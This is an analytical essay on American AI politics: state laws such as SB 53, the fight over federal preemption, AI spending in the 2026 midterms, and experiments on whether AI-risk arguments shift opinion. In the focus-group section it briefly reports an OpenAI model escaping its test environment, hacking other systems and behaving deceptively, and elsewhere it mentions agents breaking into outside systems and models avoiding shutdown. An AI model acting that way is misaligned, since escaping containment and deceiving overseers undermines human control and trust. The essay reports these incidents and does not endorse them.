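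Newsom may have had other reasons for his decision. He had asked for expert evidence and received it. Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI, and Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, so the case for California acting alone was stronger by his own standard.

Anthropic moved from qualified support for SB 1047 to a full endorsement of SB 53. Meta called the new law a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed the possibility of aligning it with federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs acknowledged that the law took start-ups' needs into account, but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. Wiener had moved the law much closer to what these companies already wanted, so most of them didn't need to change their minds about AI or government. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills that set out a framework for independent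 audits of AI systems, which SB 53 had left out.

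## How did federal preemption split both American parties?

Congress can override all state AI laws, including SB 53, and leading Republicans have urged it to do so since 2025. Other Republicans, as well as Democrats, have opposed each attempt. Democrats disagree about how much state law to give up in return for a federal law.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate's version tied this moratorium to federal money for broadband, because the Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority only if its contents concern the budget. Duffy reports in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* that the moratorium would have stopped states from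 enforcing rules on sexually explicit and political deepfakes, among others.

David Sacks supported the moratorium, which was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the House bill, which would have failed if she had voted against it. She later said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no because the moratorium violated states' rights.

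Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would block state laws that protect children online. She and Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws, but the deal soon fell apart. Blackburn then joined another Republican, Susan Collins, and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate approved the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz voted for the amendment once it was clear that he would lose.

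### An executive order and three drafts

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up after Republican governors and others objected. A draft executive order leaked at about the same time. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the draft's claim that SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk.

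A president can't repeal state laws, so in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt state child safety laws.

By then, Congress had seen that it could not easily override state laws without offering something in return, so the main proposals of 2026 combined preemption with federal rules.

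| Proposal | State rules it would override | State rules it would leave | What the federal government would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Laws that treat AI like anything else | Nothing |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | General laws; rules on deploying and using AI | Set standards; have independent organisations verify safety work |
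| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits and report incidents | General laws; rules on use; protection of minors | License evaluators; suspend dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Frontier safety laws; state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Child safety, whistleblower and liability laws | Register evaluators; ask a court to block dangerous models |

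Lori Trahan's June draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte would still have let states regulate how a bank or hospital used a model, but not how a company built it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Trahan's office confirmed in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would have preempted a California law that makes developers disclose their training data.

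In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would override fewer kinds of state law than the draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the laws it would override. State attorneys general could still sue companies that broke the new federal rules.

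*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other means. That limit would partly address the libertarian worry that a new law would add to the government's powers without limiting the old ones, but an official could still act against a company and give a different reason.

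### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that officials would first have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to them or to the evaluators. The evaluators wouldn't need a licence, so they might compete for business by offering the easiest audits.

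Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but not how leaving it available might harm the public.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that companies can shut their models down. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. In December, Dario Amodei said that he hadn't read the draft and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework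 Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Why conservatives disagree

Free-market advocates usually want a single, light national rule. Adam Thierer proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024, a year before Congress considered it. After the Senate vote, nearly 100 state AI laws remained in force and legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A large company can afford to comply with them all, but a start-up might not be able to.

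*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) presented the constitutional version of this argument to a House subcommittee. Frazier contrasted state AI rules with a California law on how farmers raise pigs, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. Farmers can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but he argued that an AI company can't afford 50 separate training runs, so one state's rule on training changes the model everyone gets. People in Ohio then live under rules made by California politicians they can't vote out. Frazier would let states regulate how people use AI and leave its development to Congress.

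His argument works well against a state law that forces companies to train their models differently. It works less well against SB 53, because a company can publish one safety plan and send the same incident report to several states without changing its model. He also thinks Congress's failure to act doesn't entitle the states to step in. If he is right, nobody would regulate AI development until Congress did.

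Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organised the letter from 17 governors against the moratorium. She and other Republican governors kept objecting after Trump publicly called for preemption, so party cues influenced them less than one might expect. But governors also have a personal interest in keeping their own power.

Child-safety conservatives such as Blackburn care mainly about which protections will survive. During the Senate fight, she argued that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own rules on children's online safety and privacy. She objected to the lack of federal rules rather than to federal power.

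Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, distrusts large technology companies. As the state's attorney general, he began investigating Google in 2017, and in 2021 he published *The Tyranny of Big Tech*. In 2023 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal licensing body for advanced AI. Two years later they introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before release. Hawley has also sponsored a bill to ban AI companions for children.

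His objections are moral as well as economic. In 2025 he told a conference of nationalist conservatives that America's founding ideals couldn't coexist with transhumanism, the ambition to surpass human nature through technology. He opposed the moratorium that year and said states should be able to try different rules. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that he was investigating AI's "existential risk" in September 2026.

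Hawley and Thierer are both conservatives, but Hawley has wanted licensing since 2023 and Thierer has fought it for just as long. Their views of big companies seem to shape their positions more than a shared conservative suspicion of government does.

### Why Democrats disagree

Trahan's critics in her own party mostly accept that AI needs a federal law, but they object to giving up state laws to get it. Roll Call reports that Ted Lieu, who helps lead the House Democrats' AI commission, agreed that the matter was urgent but said she needed support from more groups and members first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, also opposed the preemption clause in her June draft. Further left, the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act want rules so strict that few Republicans would vote for them.

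Democrats could disagree about preemption even if they had identical values. Suppose Ruth, who trusts government, expects existing state laws to cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent and a federal bill to cut it by 20 per cent. She will accept the bill even if it overrides the state laws. If she then comes to expect that the states, left alone, would cut the risk by 30 per cent within two years, she will reject the same bill, even though she trusts Washington as much as before.

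Supporters of state laws had good reason to expect little from Congress. After the 2016 election, legislators debated social media for years but left most of the regulation to judges and juries, as the journalist Casey Newton observed in an article summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). States have passed laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, all of which Cantwell cited when the Senate struck the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

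Supporters of compromise can reply that state laws protect people only as long as Congress doesn't override those laws. If a later Congress passed only a moratorium, Democrats would lose the state laws and get nothing in return.

### Is federalism a principle?

Someone committed to state authority should defend it even when they dislike what states do with it, but few of the people in this dispute do.

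Cantwell co-wrote a draft privacy law in 2024 that would have overridden most state privacy laws, in return for national protections. In December 2025, five months after defeating the moratorium, Blackburn announced a plan for a single federal rulebook on AI that would protect children and artists. Both seem willing to trade state authority for a federal law they like. Blackburn's plan is consistent with her position in the summer, when she said her opposition depended on what Congress put in place.

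Hawley's record is harder to judge. He talks about letting states experiment while proposing strong federal controls, but these positions are compatible if the federal rules set a minimum and states can go further. He would fail the test only if he supported a federal law that overrode stricter state ones.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called federal preemption a subsidy to Big Tech. A year earlier he had signed a law that stopped Florida's cities and counties from requiring employers to protect outdoor workers from heat. A strict federalist can defend both positions, because the US Constitution reserves powers to states and not to cities, but someone who thinks the most local government usually makes the best decisions can't easily support both.

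Free-market supporters of preemption could likewise show that they value national uniformity for its own sake by accepting a strict federal law to get it. Thierer opposes federal licensing, so he apparently cares more about how much regulation there is than about who writes it.

Anthropic has said that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a very strong national standard. Amodei argued against the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and proposed national transparency rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, which its 2026 draft would have overridden. The draft added outside evaluators and a way to block a model, so a defender could say it went further than SB 53. But Hashim points out that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for those evaluators or defined what makes a model safe, and the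 states couldn't have filled the gap. A law with those limits is hard to call a very strong standard for a technology that changes every few months.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so a federal law is likely to be stricter than people expected in 2025. This offers a better test of whether people's views on federalism depend on the law they expect Congress to pass. If they do, progressives should become more willing to accept preemption and free-market groups less willing.

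### One demand, many reasons

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed, left open which government should act. It called only for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The introduction lists different reasons to worry, from unemployment and the loss of civil liberties to national security and human extinction. Signers needed to accept only one of them and did not have to change their view of government. A populist could sign to stop billionaires from replacing workers, and a former national security adviser could sign because a rival might build superintelligence or lose control of it.

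The signers didn't all understand the demand the same way either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, while others wanted a real prohibition. They could also disagree about who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and whether the United States should wait if China didn't. The statement shows that a warning about AI can attract people with opposed politics, but it attracted them partly by leaving out issues they would have argued about.

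### The 2026 midterms

AI-focused super PACs spent about $72.3 million on the midterms, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Super PACs can raise unlimited money but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. Those that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and those that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The opposing network, Public First, wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in that network. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance's funders included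 AI company employees and teachers' unions.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage identifies, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who won Nancy Pelosi's former San Francisco seat in Congress. Every candidate whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost.

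The apparent triumph for supporters of AI regulation may partly reflect an extraordinary year for Democrats, who flipped more than 40 House seats and won their first Senate race in Kansas since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The table sorts the candidates Gage names by party and backer, but omits the safe seats where Leading the Future also backed winners.

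| Network | Its Democrats who won | Its Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First (stricter rules) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party predicted the 13 candidates' results better than network backing did. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the correct result for 12 of them, compared with only 8 for predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose. In one Florida district, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

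Jimmy Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the wave, because he was a Democratic congressman from a heavily Democratic part of Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance opposed him, but one race can't show that the money caused his defeat. Researchers would learn more by comparing how Public First's Democrats did with how other Democrats did in similar districts.

Some of the spending had little to do with a candidate's views on AI. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans, spent $810,000 on Susan Collins, who had helped to defeat the moratorium. It also spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan. Rogers had said in September, after a warning from Amodei, that "we must slow down development". Both candidates lost. The group may have cared more about Republican control of the Senate than about either candidate's position on AI.

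Voters' own accounts are also ambiguous. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people can call many things a major factor. Newton thought high prices, the war with Iran and corruption did more damage to Republicans than AI did. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also concluded that AI hadn't decided most people's votes.

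Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think about AI infrastructure, because people voted on data centres rather than parties. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Opponents probably got these measures onto the ballot where data centres were already unpopular, so the results don't represent the whole country.

### A map of six factions

Gage wrote her guide for the Higher Ground Institute, the non-profit partner of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic and progressive campaigns. She divides the people who influence American AI politics into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists.

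The map helps explain why two groups that want regulation might oppose each other. AI Safety donors worry that the technology could be catastrophic and want both parties to support rules. AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Money from Anthropic helps the donors' bipartisan strategy, but it makes it awkward for Democrats to present themselves as opponents of the industry.

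The institute's politics may affect how the map divides people. The map has four categories for people outside the political right and only two for conservatives, with no obvious place for a governor who defends state authority or a senator who worries mainly about children. Republicans of these two kinds mattered most in the fight over preemption. "Tech Right" is also an odd name for a network that supports Democrats through one of its committees. To Gage's credit, she warns that the populists' perfect record is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

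### Where the alliances would break

The senators and governors who defeated the moratorium agreed that Congress shouldn't cancel state laws and offer nothing in return. A strong federal bill would divide them. Cantwell and Blackburn have both shown that they would accept preemption in exchange for the right federal protections, but a governor might refuse any such trade. They would also disagree about which protections are enough, since protections for children might satisfy Blackburn and do nothing about catastrophic risk.

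Left-wing and right-wing opponents of data centres agree that a town should be able to refuse one. But some on the left want to halt construction nationally, while a Republican voter may be happy for the data centre to be built in the next state. The alliance might also break if the companies offered towns cheaper electricity and a share of the profits, which would satisfy people who object to the costs but not people who object to AI.

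Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the midterms gave her party a mandate and that it can't wait until 2028. Her alliance with Obernolte may now be harder to maintain because Democrats need fewer Republican votes. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with as many as 261 House members and with 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes that most bills require. He expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first months of 2027.

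Trump could veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes the threat will keep the law light, while Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong one after such a heavy defeat. With those numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override a veto. They would have to start with people like Hawley, who already wants licensing but may not want to give Democrats the credit.

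## Do AI risk arguments change minds across political lines?

The politicians in the preemption fight chose their own sources and advisers, so their votes can't show how much arguments about AI risk influenced them. Experiments give better evidence because researchers decide at random who sees an argument. Reading a short warning about AI has typically moved people's policy preferences by less than ten percentage points, and in one large experiment the left and right responded about equally. Researchers don't yet know whether such warnings also change how much people trust governments or companies.

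### A speech about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested three speeches by an invented politician on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). In the pessimistic speech, the politician warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI. A balanced speech combined the two. A control group of 3,304 people read no speech.

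In the control group, 64 per cent thought policymakers should intervene on automation and AI. The table shows how many percentage points each speech added to that figure. Brackets mark results that could easily be due to chance.

| | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries | −2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| United States | −5.7 | (2.8) | 6.3 |
| Germany | (−2.4) | (0.3) | (2.7) |
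| Italy | (0.4) | 8.5 | 10.8 |

Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by political ideology. They describe the three countries as similar, but Italians responded much more strongly to the pessimistic speech than Germans did, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The speeches' effects did depend on people's earlier beliefs about AI. Before the speeches, participants described in their own words how AI was affecting jobs. About 37 per cent were pessimistic, 11 per cent were optimistic, and the rest gave a balanced answer or had no clear view. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among the pessimists. The pessimistic speech made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view of intervention, and this effect was strongest among the optimists.

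People changed their views most when a speech contradicted them, which counts against a simple version of motivated reasoning. If they had mainly wanted to protect their opinions, they would have welcomed the speech they agreed with and found fault with the other one. The result is consistent with Bayes' rule, because an argument that someone has already heard and accepted shouldn't change their view much further. Another explanation is that the pessimists were already so worried about jobs that the pessimistic speech couldn't worry them much more.

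The experiment is also a weak test of cultural cognition, which predicts that individualists would resist a promise to protect workers and egalitarians would welcome it. After the pessimistic speech, the share willing to sign a petition for such protection rose by 1.8 points among individualists and 1.9 points among egalitarians. Both increases could be chance, and many people belong to both groups because the two scales measure different things, but there is no sign of the predicted divide. The speeches named no party, so people could agree with them without siding with a political opponent. They might have divided people more if Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders had given them.

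All three speeches slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, even the optimistic one, which had reduced support for intervention in general. Perhaps reading any speech made people think about AI for longer than the control group did, so they ticked more of the policies listed.

The effects didn't last either. About two months later, 2,991 participants answered again, and the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. By then Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, so participants had other political news to think about.

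The effects would probably be smaller still outside a survey, because most people hear about AI risk in passing and aren't paid to concentrate on it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued for a political view moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question, while eight weeks of unannounced persuasion moved it by 1 point.

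### Would a warning of catastrophe work the same way?

How people respond to a speech about jobs may be a poor guide to how they respond to warnings of catastrophe. Most people know someone who has lost a job, whereas the argument that AI could escape human control depends on several unfamiliar steps. Protecting workers also doesn't require giving anyone the power to block a model, so someone like Colin in the earlier example could support it without worrying about q, the risk that officials abuse such a power. People might be easier to persuade about catastrophe, though, because fewer of them have settled opinions about it.

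Briefly mentioning extinction seems to have little effect on support for developing AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who saw it, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who did not. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's later experiments, described earlier, did make people more worried about catastrophe, but people can worry about catastrophe without supporting licensing or a treaty.

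Longer texts have had clearer effects on people's policy views. In May 2024, researchers showed Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the dangers of AI, and compared both groups with people who had read only a definition of AI. The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 on a seven-point scale, almost three times as much as the positive article raised it. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the positive article had no clear effect on it. But the articles were mostly about jobs, schools, health care and public safety, and the researchers left differences between groups of readers to later work.

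### Deception in election campaigns

Warning people about one kind of harm from AI can increase their support for much broader restrictions on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) describes a June 2024 experiment in which some Americans read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for instance by impersonating candidates. Participants then said whether the development and use of powerful AI systems should pause immediately. Support for a pause was 38 per cent among those who had read about deception and 29 per cent in the control group. Each group had just under 500 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percentage points.

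In a second experiment, Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 people, split about equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some read about deception by Republican candidates, some read about deception by Democratic candidates, and the rest read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported the ban, even though in 2024 Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. This may be because the question did not specify who would enforce the ban, and because Republicans had been more worried about AI than Democrats the year before.

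Democrats became significantly more supportive of a ban after reading about deception, whichever party's candidates were responsible. If they had been reasoning to protect their party, they would probably have reacted less strongly to deception by its own candidates. Jungherr and colleagues report no such increase among Republicans, although support could have risen, since 61 per cent of them didn't support the ban to begin with. Learning about a new danger may not have overcome their dislike of government controls, but the experiment can't show this.

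The researchers also measured how favourably partisans viewed their own party, which is close to a political prior but not the same as trust in the state. Partisans recognised that their party's deception broke the norms of campaigning, yet they rated the party as favourably as the control group did. Democrats who read about deception by Democratic candidates became keener to ban AI but no less fond of their party. In this study, at least, people changed their view of a policy more readily than their political loyalties.

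### Fitting the message to the audience

Campaigners have begun testing which warnings appeal to whom. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public about AI risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest participants.

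Existential risk may have ranked low because it was vague rather than because people refuse to think about disasters, since an AI-designed biological weapon would also be a catastrophe. The rankings also don't measure persuasion. A message about extinction could rank last and still change more minds than a message about children that ranked first because nearly everyone already agreed with it.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. This campaign research was meant to find a script that would win support for safety rules. Engagious reports no sample sizes or scores.

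The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August, more details had come out about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked into other systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this incident and found the new script much more persuasive. Many participants had never heard of the incident and were horrified.

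The comparison between July and August is suggestive at best, since the August script differed in other ways, including an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction. But it makes sense that an incident would persuade people who distrust the person giving a warning. To believe Altman, a listener has to decide what he stands to gain. Believing in an incident that his own company has acknowledged depends less on trusting his motives.

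After hearing about the risks, conservatives still distrusted bureaucracy but grudgingly accepted government regulation. They preferred specific rules, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals also liked the specific rules but doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

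In July, participants already supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the warnings may have added little to that support. It is therefore unclear whether the argument changed the conservatives' policy preferences without reducing their distrust.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and gave counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. This probability corresponds closely to p, the risk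 without licensing in the earlier example.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because people chose between seven ranges, so the median could only move in large steps.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though this group is too small to say much about experts in general. As with the speeches about jobs, the argument had the most effect on people who hadn't already taken it into account.

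The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts human extinction, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of voters in a 2023 national poll. About 180 people attended, so roughly half are missing from the comparison, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares also had a stake in the result.

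The study had no control group. Little besides the talk could have changed people's minds in an hour, but they may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted after hearing a persuasive speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this problem and point out that the answers were anonymous. A control group at an unrelated lecture would at least have shown how much people's answers vary when asked the same question twice.

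Such estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X". The Harvard audience chose from the same ranges both times, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the numbers.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask about party, trust in government or support for any policy. Someone could have been convinced that the risk was 70 per cent and still thought MIRI's treaty would give governments too much power.

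### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps people need more than an hour to change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They had eight weeks to read, write and argue, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

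Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a near-permanent collapse of the population or economy.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. It isn't clear that the arguments caused even this change. Six people in that group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

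Those three seem to have based their estimates of the danger partly on a belief about politics. Unlike the Harvard audience, the forecasters had to allow for the chance that governments would step in. Someone who trusts governments to respond well should therefore give a lower estimate than someone who agrees about the technology but expects governments to fail. Rosenberg and colleagues list whether society would respond adequately among the main points on which the groups differed. Researchers who want to separate fear of AI from trust in the state should tell respondents which policies to assume, as the Harvard survey did.

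Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group were more willing to trust such reasoning, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many large animals. People held these general outlooks before considering AI, and eight weeks of argument barely changed them. But the outlooks aren't views about states, companies or international bodies, and 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't represent the public.

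The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making most people miserable at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. One sceptic thought a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. So people may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on how likely disaster is, provided they agree that the policy's own risks are small.

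The sceptics said that mainly demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them. Both groups thought it important whether testers would find, by 2030, AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that settling this could be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them. These estimates date from 2023, before AI agents had broken into outside systems, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

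### The missing test of trust

None of the studies reviewed here measured people's trust in states or companies both before and after an argument about AI risk. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in states and companies, but only once. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,491 Americans on whether news about AI affects trust in AI itself, rather than in states or companies.

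Battiston and colleagues came closest, asking participants after the speeches how much they trusted the government, political parties, trade unions and "tech tycoons". Because they assigned the speeches at random, comparing the groups' answers would show whether the pessimistic speech changed trust on average. They don't report that comparison, and it would in any case only show the effect of a speech about jobs.

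Some evidence suggests that reading about AI can affect people's broader outlook. In the May 2024 experiment with mock news articles, people who read about AI's dangers were less inclined to think that science can overcome almost any problem. The shift was about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Trust in governments may be harder to change, since most people have years of experience with taxes, schools and police.

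Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment in which some participants would think about their economic group and others about their cultural group before giving their views on AI policy. The experiment doesn't include an argument about AI risk or measure trust in institutions, so it won't fill the gap either.

Several weeks before reading about AI, participants in a suitable experiment would say how much they trust companies, international bodies and the regulators of medicines and nuclear power. They would also estimate p and q and say whether they support licensing. The trust questions should not name the president, because Americans' trust in "the government" changes with the party in office.

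The researchers would then randomly assign participants to four groups. Three would read the same account of how frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. One group's version would include no remedy, another's would include licensing, and the third's would include a remedy that gives officials less power, such as liability. The fourth group would read an unrelated text of the same length, so that every group reads something. Everyone would answer the original questions again immediately afterwards and a month later.

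The table shows what would distinguish the main possibilities among people who began by distrusting regulators.

| Effect of the argument | Estimate of p | Support for licensing | Trust in medicine regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the prior | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Changes only the policy | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| Changes only the view of danger | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
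| Rejected to fit the prior | Rises less when the text proposes licensing | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in trust of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary), researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 800 if they could use each person's earlier answers and these closely predicted the later ones. Detecting a difference of that size between how the left and right respond would take four times as many, or about 12,800 people in all, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues recruited. Wang planned for 600 to 800 participants, enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two of the experiment's groups, or about half a standard deviation between how two kinds of people respond.

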